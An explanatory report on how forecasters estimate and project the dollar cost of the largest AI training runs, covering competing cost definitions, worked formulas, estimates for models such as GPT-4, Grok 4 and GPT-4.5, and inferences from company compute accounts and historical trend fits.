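# Methods for forecasting spending on the largest AI training runs

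## What is being forecast, and in which dollars

An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set them, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. This computation is called a training run. A developer carries out many training runs, most of them small tests. The final training run is the single long computation that produces the finished model's weights, and it excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts. The amount of arithmetic in a run is its compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

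Forecasters of training spending estimate how much the most expensive run will cost, in dollars, in some future year. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which drew on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, cost about $900 to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023 cost about $191 million. Forecasts made in the same year have differed more than a hundredfold, mostly because forecasters started from different costs and assumed different growth rates.

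### Why anyone forecasts the cost

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability rely heavily on compute, because models with more training compute tend to do better on tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calculates the compute of the largest future run by multiplying three inputs: the money spent on the computing cluster, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys (its price-performance), and the length of the run. A spending estimate that is off by a factor of ten therefore makes the compute estimate off by the same factor.

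Higher spending has also been the main driver of growth in training compute so far. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning those with the most compute for their time, has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs about 3.5 times a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the improvement in chips gives about 5.2 times a year, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest, though the periods do not match exactly.

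Cost forecasts are also used to work out who will be able to compete. Stanford HAI observed in 2024 that rising costs had in effect shut universities out of building leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats rising costs as one of the limits on what a single country can achieve with its own AI. Entering the field costs more than any one training run, because somebody has to pay for the machines first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

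Spending forecasts also matter to regulators, because the number of models above a compute threshold depends on how much developers spend. The European Union's AI Act treats models above 10^25 FLOP as a possible source of "systemic risk". Epoch AI projected 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if the largest cluster costs $200 billion, 61 if it costs $30 billion, and 528 if it costs $1 trillion, although the last two scenarios also changed how many developers were near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started from the total stock of AI compute and projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing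 it.

### Four costs for one model

"The cost of GPT-4" can mean at least four different things, and the largest of them is about twenty times the smallest.

A developer still owns its chips when a run ends and can use them for the next one, so it makes sense to charge the run only for the part of the hardware's value that it used up, usually with the energy bill added. This is called the amortised cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at about $40 million for GPT-4.

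The acquisition cost is the up-front price of the whole computing cluster used for the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated it at $800 million for GPT-4. The ratio between the two figures depends on how long the run lasts and how old the chips are when it begins.

An outsider who knows neither the purchase price nor the age of the chips can multiply the chip-hours in the run by a public rental price per chip-hour. That gives the cloud-price cost, which Stanford HAI estimated at about $78 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-price costs were about twice as high as amortised costs on average. They expect cloud-price estimates to be too high for frontier models, because the big developers mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements.

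The last measure, development cost, covers the final run plus experiments, other compute and research staff. In the same paper, the amortised hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 came to about $90 million, excluding staff pay. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total across the four models examined this way, which would put GPT-4's full development cost at about $140 million to $190 million.

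OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, without saying what the figure included. It fits the development cost best, but it is also compatible with the amortised estimate of $40 million. Cottier and colleagues give their amortised estimates for models trained on ordinary graphics chips a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value, or about $12 million to $160 million here. Altman's remark therefore cannot settle which definition of cost he was using, and forecasters have often had little more than such remarks to start from.

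How bold a forecast is also depends on how it defines cost. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that someone would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean an amortised cost, which would have been well above the historical trend. If he meant the price of a cluster, his figure was barely higher than the price of the hardware used to train GPT-4.

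Which cost to use depends on the question. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of training and running models over a long period, and acquisition cost for estimating the capital that a newcomer must raise and put at risk. Some forecasters report both. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, lists separate costs for the cluster and the training run for each of seven model generations.

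Legislators have preferred cloud prices, presumably because anyone can look them up. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and whose final run cost more than $100 million at average published US cloud prices. GPT-4, at $78 million, would have fallen below the dollar threshold, but its acquisition cost was about eight times that threshold. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the dollar test, keeps the 10^26 operations, and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Without the dollar test, a cost forecast now bears on New York's rule only indirectly, through the compute that the money buys.

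Forecasters in 2026 need to distinguish carefully between the cost of a final training run and the cost of all the development around it. For the models of 2020 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Company accounts now suggest a much wider gap. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts 2025 spending on research and development compute at $8.3 billion for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Anthropic, in each case more than ten times the estimated final-run cost of the versions the company released that year. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because a company's yearly research budget also covers unreleased models and work on next year's. Still, a forecaster who halves a company's research budget to estimate the cost of one run will probably get a figure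 that is far too high.

Forecasters who agree on every price can still disagree about where the final run ends, because that boundary is a matter of choice. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model on narrower data and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. New York's new text counts the compute for these later stages towards the 10^26 operations. In its breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI counted as final the runs that directly produced the released versions.

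### Growth rates and the general equation

Forecasters express growth in three ways. The first is the annual growth factor, such as 2.4 times a year. The base-10 logarithm of that factor gives orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The doubling time follows from the OOM figure:

doubling time in years = log10(2) / (OOM per year) = 0.301 / (OOM per year)

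Take the growth rate of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for amortised costs. The logarithm of 2.4 is 0.38, so costs grew by 0.38 OOM a year. Dividing 0.301 by 0.38 gives 0.79 years, a little over nine months. The same steps turn the other rates in this field into common units:

| Quantity | Factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of frontier runs since 2016 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 9 months |
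| Amortised cost of frontier runs since 2020 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 months |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 21 months |
| Anything that doubles every year | 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |

Logarithms are convenient here because growth that multiplies in dollars merely adds in OOMs. Almost every forecast of training cost is some version of one equation:

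log10(future cost) = log10(starting cost) + growth rate × years

The growth rate is in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. If a run costs $100 million (10^8 dollars) today and costs double every year, the growth rate is about 0.3 OOM per year. After five years the right-hand side is 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.5, and 10^9.5 dollars is about $3.2 billion.

The main forecasting methods differ in how they choose values for the terms. Trend extrapolation takes the starting cost from recent runs and the growth rate from a line fitted to past costs. A second method multiplies the cost of a current project by a single factor chosen by the forecaster, whose logarithm replaces growth rate times years. A third starts with a spending ceiling, such as a company's budget or a share of a country's GDP, and works back to what one run could cost or when the trend would reach the ceiling. A forecast's anchor is the cost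 figure it starts from, whether that is today's cost or a ceiling.

In the equation, the choice of definition mostly changes the starting cost, because Cottier and colleagues found nearly the same growth under all three definitions, 2.4 times a year for amortised cost and 2.5 times for both cloud-price and acquisition cost. GPT-4's acquisition cost is twenty times its amortised cost, a difference of 1.3 OOM. At 0.38 OOM a year, that equals almost three and a half years of growth. Two people who agree on the trend and on every fact about GPT-4 could therefore forecast the first ten-billion-dollar run more than three years apart because they define cost differently.

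The growth rates could diverge. If runs get longer, each one uses up more of its cluster's value, so amortised cost should rise faster than acquisition cost. Cottier and colleagues calculated that, with training times growing 1.2 times a year, acquisition costs should have grown only about 2 times a year. They measured 2.5 times, and attributed the discrepancy to the different sets of models behind each figure.

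### Price year, dates and unreleased models

A forecast also needs to specify which year's dollars it uses. Cottier and colleagues report costs in 2023 dollars, while Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars. Inflation of 3 percent a year adds about 16 percent over five years, which is trivial compared with a factor of twenty. Inflation matters more for legal thresholds fixed in dollars, which shrink in real terms if nobody adjusts them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have tied its dollar threshold to inflation, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

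Ambiguous dates cause a larger error than inflation. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI released it in March 2023. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, it grows about 1.7 times in those seven months, so the forecast cost of "the most expensive run of 2027" could differ noticeably depending on whether the forecaster dates runs by the end of training or by release.

Forecasts may also miss models that are never released. Cottier and colleagues projected the cost of only the most expensive publicly announced model, and Epoch AI likewise counts only models that the public knows about. In May 2025, Epoch AI judged that the largest models at any given time would probably be public. If developers keep their largest models for internal use, that judgement is wrong and public data will understate the top of the range. For some purposes, unreleased models matter as much as public ones.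 Andrš (2026), for example, points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

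## Estimating what a training run costs, from GPT-3 to the largest runs of 2026

Developers almost never publish what a training run cost, so a forecast usually has to start from an estimate. Outsiders base this estimate on what the developer has disclosed: the type and number of chips, the length of the run, its compute, or sometimes only a remark in an interview. They then calculate the cost with one of three formulas, depending mostly on which facts are missing.

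### The value a run uses up

To find the amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues first work out what it costs to put each chip into service. This includes the chip, the server that houses it with memory and ordinary processors, and the network that connects the servers. They compared the prices of three Nvidia chips with those of complete servers and found that the server multiplies the cost per chip by about 1.64. Networking multiplies it by a further 1.23. A $20,000 chip therefore costs about $40,000 once installed in a cluster.

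Newer and better chips then erode that value. Cottier and colleagues assume that it falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which the price-performance of machine-learning chips had been improving. They call this rate r. Multiplying r by ln 10, the natural logarithm of ten (about 2.303), turns it into a continuous rate of about 32 percent a year. The calculation then has two steps:

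starting value per chip = acquisition cost per chip / exp(age in years × r × ln 10)

amortised hardware cost = starting value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. A year has 8,760 hours, so the term in brackets is the size of the run in chip-years.

A cluster of 25,000 chips at $40,000 each costs $1 billion. If the cluster is one year old when a 90-day run begins, each chip is worth 72 percent of its original cost, or about $29,000. The run uses 54 million chip-hours, or roughly 6,160 chip-years. Multiplying $29,000 by 6,160 and then by the annual depreciation rate of 0.322 gives a cost of about $58 million. This is less than 6 percent of the cluster's purchase price, even though the run occupies the cluster for a quarter of a year.

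The second step treats the loss of value as a straight line, although it is a curve. The exact version gives $55 million here, so the simplification makes little difference. Cottier and colleagues accept it because they could find chip-hours more often and more reliably than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

Electricity is an additional cost. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. To estimate a data centre's power draw per chip, Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips rarely run at their maximum, which gives 1.28 kilowatts. Over 54 million chip-hours, the example cluster would use about 69 gigawatt-hours, which costs $7 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. This brings the amortised cost of the run to about $65 million.

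The assumed rate of depreciation has a modest effect on the estimates. When Cottier and colleagues lowered it from 0.14 to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15 percent on average, and when they raised it to 0.18, their estimates rose by 10 percent. Faster depreciation leaves the cluster worth less when the run begins but increases the share of its value lost during the run, and these effects partly cancel.

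### Rental prices and the shortcut from compute

The cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price, so it requires neither a purchase date nor a depreciation rate. At $2 an hour, the 54 million chip-hours in the example cost $108 million. The hard part is choosing the price. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to the cloud company its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and took the listed price closest to the date when the developer would have obtained the hardware. By default they used the three-year commitment price, even for much shorter runs, because they had asked cloud companies for quotes and found that customers can negotiate well below list prices.

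Sometimes nobody outside the company knows the chip-hours, but the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. For a language model, compute is roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) goes straight from compute to dollars:

hardware cost = FLOP / (price-performance × utilisation × lifetime)

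Price-performance here means the chip's peak speed per dollar. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves, which Epoch AI set at 35 percent for every model. Lifetime is the period before the developer replaces the chip, which Epoch AI set at two years. The product of the terms in brackets is the number of operations that one dollar of hardware performs over its lifetime.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, shows how this works. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia V100 chips, which sold for about $11,500 and had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, or 10.9 billion operations per second per dollar. At 35 percent utilisation for two years, each dollar buys about 2.4 × 10^17 operations. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10^23, so the final run cost about $1.3 million. Cottier and colleagues, using a more detailed method, estimated that the hardware for GPT-3's whole development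 cost $4 million. Dividing by their median ratio of development compute to final-run compute, 2.2, gives about $1.8 million for the final run, which is close to the first estimate given how little the two methods have in common.

Some of the closeness is luck. The shortcut counts only the bare chip, which halves the cost, but it also writes the chip off within two years, which raises it again. The same thing happens with the example cluster, whose 54 million chip-hours at 35 percent of an H100's peak speed amount to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP:

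| Method | Facts required | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Chip-hours, purchase price, age of the chips, power use | $65 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours, rental price | $108 million |
| Shortcut from compute | FLOP, price-performance, assumed utilisation and lifetime | $62 million |

### How far off the estimates can be

Estimates for real models have differed much more. Those for PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, have ranged from $3.2 million to $23.1 million. The shortcut gives the low end. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematics, at $3.27 million, the highest in its data at the time.

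Differences in method can produce a sevenfold gap between estimates without anyone having made a mistake. Epoch AI took price-performance from a trend line through 470 graphics chips. When it instead used the price and speed of the chips that developers had actually trained on, costs were about twice as high on average. Switching from amortised costs to cloud prices makes a similar difference. Including servers and networking doubles the hardware cost again, although writing the hardware off more slowly offsets part of that increase.

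PaLM was also hard to price because Google trained it on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it has never sold. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost about $2,200 based on the manufacturing cost of a comparable Nvidia chip, and about $12,100 based on the retail price of a chip with the same performance. They considered the first figure too low because it leaves out Google's design costs, and the second too high because it includes a chip seller's markup, so they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. They estimate that their amortised costs for models trained on TPUs could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

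Private discounts also make the rental price harder to determine, and prices can differ widely even within one company. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The filing gives no price per chip-hour for either kind.

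Very few models have cost estimates that can be checked against actual spending, and Cottier and colleagues found two. BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, had a budget of about $3 million, and its final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate was $0.8 million and their cloud-price estimate was $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or about $2 million. Their amortised estimate was $0.7 million and their cloud-price estimate was $1.5 million.

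The amortised method's estimate was too low both times, by about a third for BLOOM and almost two-thirds for OPT-175B. Two small models are weak evidence for any correction, and the round hourly figure in a logbook may itself be a rental price. Still, forecasters who rely on amortised estimates have some reason to suspect that they are low.

### The largest run on record

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems. In September 2026 it listed the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, about twelve times its estimate of the amortised cost of GPT-4.

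Epoch AI calculated that number in two ways, and both gave $490 million. The first multiplied an estimated 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days, by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. For older models, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice the amortised cost, but the choice between the two definitions makes no difference to the current record.

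The agreement only checks the price of a chip-hour, since both calculations use the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI derived that estimate from xAI's disclosures about its previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much xAI then scaled up. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague. Cottier and colleagues treat chip-hours as uncertain by a factor of about three. If that holds for Grok 4, the run cost between $160 million and $1.5 billion.

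The compute estimate offers a partial test. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million hours, each H100 would have to run at 57 percent of its peak speed in the usual 16-bit number format, well above the 35 percent assumed in the shortcut. At 35 percent, the run would have taken about 400 million hours and cost $800 million. The original figure looks reasonable if xAI did much of the training in an 8-bit format, which is less precise but considerably faster on these chips.

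It is also uncertain whether Grok 4 was the most expensive run, because GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, may have cost more. Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster than about its compute. It estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a total of $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million. That range contains the entire central range of the Grok 4 estimate.

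In the public data, no later model has clearly cost more to train than Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars, a level those two models had already reached in 2025.

One explanation is that developers actually stopped making their largest runs larger for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting their compute into experiments on training methods, and notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models despite its record amount of training data. But the database could also look flat because companies have stopped disclosing what outsiders need to estimate compute, and even a public model counts only if Epoch AI can make that estimate. Epoch AI had very little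 information about some of Anthropic's models. It labelled its compute figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, and it worked out the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a statement that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so converting that figure back into dollars only reproduces the stated cost.

### Working from company accounts

Companies disclose much more about their total spending than about what they spend on individual models. A forecaster can start with a company's total compute spending, estimate the share that went to final training runs, and then estimate how much of that went to the largest run.

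OpenAI's accounts for 2024 are the best-studied case. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, the cost of which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted the full $2 billion of research compute in 2024. That brought research and development (R&D) compute to about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data and other development work.

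Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, has explained that developers spend so much this way because they want to know the algorithm is right before they bet on a long and costly run.

Final training runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish that spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models that each company released about a quarter later. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

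MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. For a company at the frontier, 10 percent seems the best guess, although it comes from one company in one year. The share was higher in earlier projects. BLOOM's final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, and Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of its largest run.

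Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the stock-market filing, gives $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Epoch AI estimated, again from press reports, that the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on top of its $4.1 billion for R&D compute.

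OpenAI spends more on compute, but its spending is less well documented. Epoch AI cites reports from 2025 that put that year's cloud compute spending at more than $15 billion, and says the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion. Its total costs were therefore about $21 billion, which is at least consistent with the commitment, since $50 billion spread evenly over the year would be $12.5 billion per quarter.

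| Company and period | Compute spending | Of which R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | more than $15 billion | $8.3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | about $50 billion | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | unknown |

To estimate the cost of a single run from these totals, a forecaster first needs R&D's share of compute spending in 2026, which neither company has published. At Anthropic the share was about 60 percent in 2025, but it has probably fallen. The company spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, its revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have required more than $10 billion of inference, more than its whole compute bill. Inference must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue. If it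 now costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, a little under half of compute spending goes to R&D.

If R&D took half of Anthropic's $18.8 billion and final runs took a tenth of that half, all the final runs of those nine months would have cost about $940 million together. GPT-4.5 accounted for nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs in the year it was trained. If Anthropic's largest run accounted for between half and four-fifths of the $940 million, it would have cost about $470 million to $750 million.

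R&D made up about 55 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. Applying that share to $50 billion, and then the 9.6 percent share for final runs, gives $2.6 billion for the year. But models released during 2026 mostly drew on spending from a few months earlier. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, so moving the window back one quarter lowers the total to about $2 billion. The largest run would then have cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

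These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Using MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent would more than double them. They also depend on when the run took place. Based on Sacra's ratios, Anthropic's compute bill was about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so a run that finished in June drew on a much smaller budget than one that finished in September.

### Cluster size times duration

The arithmetic used to estimate GPT-4.5's cost also works for 2026 runs if the cluster's size is known, but no leading developer has published this for its newest models. Outsiders do know how much compute exists, which puts an upper limit on the cluster's size.

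According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. If Anthropic used the whole site for one 90-day run, the run would use 1.5 billion H100-hours and cost about $3 billion at $2 an hour. The depreciation formula gives $2.8 billion for new hardware before electricity. This estimate is somewhat too high, because buildings and power equipment keep their value longer than chips do. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI, and a 90-day run using all of it would cost about $6.5 billion at the same hourly rate.

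A developer is unlikely to come near these limits, since the same chips have to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI's history suggests a more realistic fraction. At $2 per chip-hour, its 2024 compute bill would have paid for about 390,000 H100s running all year, and GPT-4.5 was trained on about 63,000, or a sixth of that number. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company later had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Using a sixth of those, roughly 280,000, would cost $1.2 billion for 90 days or $1.6 billion for 122 days, the length of GPT-4.5's run.

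This estimate falls at the top of the range from OpenAI's accounts, but the two results are not fully independent, because both treat GPT-4.5 as typical of how OpenAI divides its compute. If the company has since shifted from one very large run to several medium-sized ones, both results are too high.

The price of $2 per H100-hour is also uncertain. Newer chips do the same work for less money, which should lower the price, but Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts show that developers in a hurry have recently been paying more.

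### Where one run ends

Reinforcement learning also makes the final run harder to price. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating long answers, which chips do far less efficiently than processing existing text. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

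At 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s take 80 million chip-hours and cost $160 million. At 10 percent utilisation, the same operations take 280 million chip-hours and cost $560 million. As reinforcement learning grows, a developer's costs can therefore rise much faster than its compute, and the shortcut from FLOP will underestimate them unless the forecaster prices the two stages separately.

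Developers also reuse the expensive early stage of training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, presumably started from GPT-4o or its smaller version. Epoch AI guessed that the additional training took between 1 and 30 percent of the original compute. For later updates of GPT-4o itself, it guessed 1 to 100 percent. An estimate of o3's cost can include only the additional training or also the whole cost of GPT-4o, and the two figures may differ by a factor of a hundred. Denain and Wu count the shared stage once when they add up a company's spending, which is right for a total but doesn't settle which model's cost should include it.

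The number of products a company releases doesn't show how many large training runs it did. One run can produce two products, as with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Sacra explains are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A large run can also produce no product at all. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai count the cost of training unreleased models as research, so outsiders can't separate it from the cost of thousands of small experiments. If a company's largest run of the year produced an unreleased model, a 10 percent share for final runs is too low for estimating the cost of its most expensive run.

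### A starting cost for late 2026

The database figure is $490 million, for a model that was already more than a year old by late 2026. Estimates from the accounts are $470 million to $750 million for Anthropic and $1 billion to $1.6 billion for OpenAI, and the estimate from OpenAI's cluster is $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. The database figure rests on much stronger evidence than these more current estimates, but it is probably out of date. The largest run could have stayed at $490 million only if spending on final runs had barely grown while overall compute spending at both companies grew threefold or fourfold a year.

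A reasonable central estimate for the cost of the most expensive final run completed by late 2026 is about $1 billion, with a range of $500 million to $2 billion. The base-10 logarithm of the starting cost in the general forecasting equation is therefore 9.0, plus or minus 0.3. An error of 0.3 shifts the forecast date for reaching any given cost by about nine months if costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and by less if they grow faster.

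This is close to what a developer would pay to rent the chip-hours. The amortised cost could be about the same, as it was for Grok 4, or about half as much, as it was for models before 2024. The acquisition cost is far higher, at about $14 billion for a cluster of 280,000 H100-equivalents, based on New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings.

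## Extending the historical cost trend

Besides a starting cost of about $1 billion, the forecast needs a growth rate. Most forecasters estimate it by extending the trend in past costs. The choice of which training runs to include has by itself moved the estimate from 1.6x to more than 3x per year.

### Fitting a line to past costs

GPT-3's final run cost about $1.8 million in mid-2020, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an amortised cost of about $40 million. The base-10 logarithms of these costs are 6.26 and 7.60. The cost therefore rose by 1.34 orders of magnitude in 2.8 years, or 0.48 a year, roughly tripling every year.

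With dozens of runs, no straight line passes through every point, so forecasters use log-linear regression. They write

log10(cost) = a + b × year

and choose the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope, b, is the growth rate in OOM a year. Taking logarithms stops the newest runs, which can cost a thousand times as much as the oldest, from dominating the fit.

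Errors in the cost estimates change the slope of the trend only if their size relative to the true cost changes over time. If every estimate is half the true cost, the line sits 0.3 orders of magnitude too low but rises just as fast. This is why Cottier and colleagues could find nearly the same growth rate under definitions of cost that give figures twentyfold apart for GPT-4.

Ben Cottier, who led that 2024 paper, also wrote Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs, which shows where the uncertainty ranges come from. Cottier drew 1,000 random samples from the data, with some systems appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and refitted the line to each sample. The middle 90 percent of the slopes formed the interval. Cottier also multiplied every system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 each time, which hardly changed the growth rate. An interval of this kind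 accounts for chance variation within one dataset, but not for the possibility that the dataset was the wrong one or that the trend won't last.

A fitted line also describes the average system in the sample rather than the largest one. Forecasters usually estimate the cost of the largest run by applying the line's slope to the current record, which assumes that the record will stay as far above the average as it is now.

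### Dividing compute growth by price-performance growth

A forecaster without cost estimates can calculate how fast training costs are growing by dividing the annual growth in compute by the annual growth in price-performance. Epoch AI's late-2026 figures are 5 times a year for compute and 1.49 times a year for price-performance, which implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year. This is close to the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI gives for training costs.

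Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals of 4 to 6 times a year for growth in training compute and 1.36 to 1.66 times a year for growth in chip performance per dollar. If the two errors are independent, the interval for cost growth is about 2.7 to 4.2 times a year. After five years, the high projection of cost is more than nine times the low one.

The price-performance figure also averages over a period of very uneven growth. Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly chip sales from 2023 through 2025, dividing the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then by close to 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. If compute grew 5 times a year throughout, costs must have grown about 4.7 times a year in the earlier period and about 2.5 times a year in the later one.

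Training runs need not follow chip sales so closely. xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s, and the performance per dollar of an H100 rose by only a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, because of a lower price and general inflation. Epoch AI's measure also multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same in both formats. A developer who switches to the 8-bit format gets more operations per dollar, so the division then overstates the growth in cost.

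The method works best as a check on a regression. In the 2023 study, subtracting the growth in price-performance (0.12 OOM a year) from the growth in compute (0.7) gave cost growth of 0.58 OOM a year, compared with 0.51 from the regression on costs. The two results were likely to be close because Cottier had calculated the costs from compute and the price-performance trend.

### What the trend studies found

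OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known early study, measured compute rather than dollars. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11-fold a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute.

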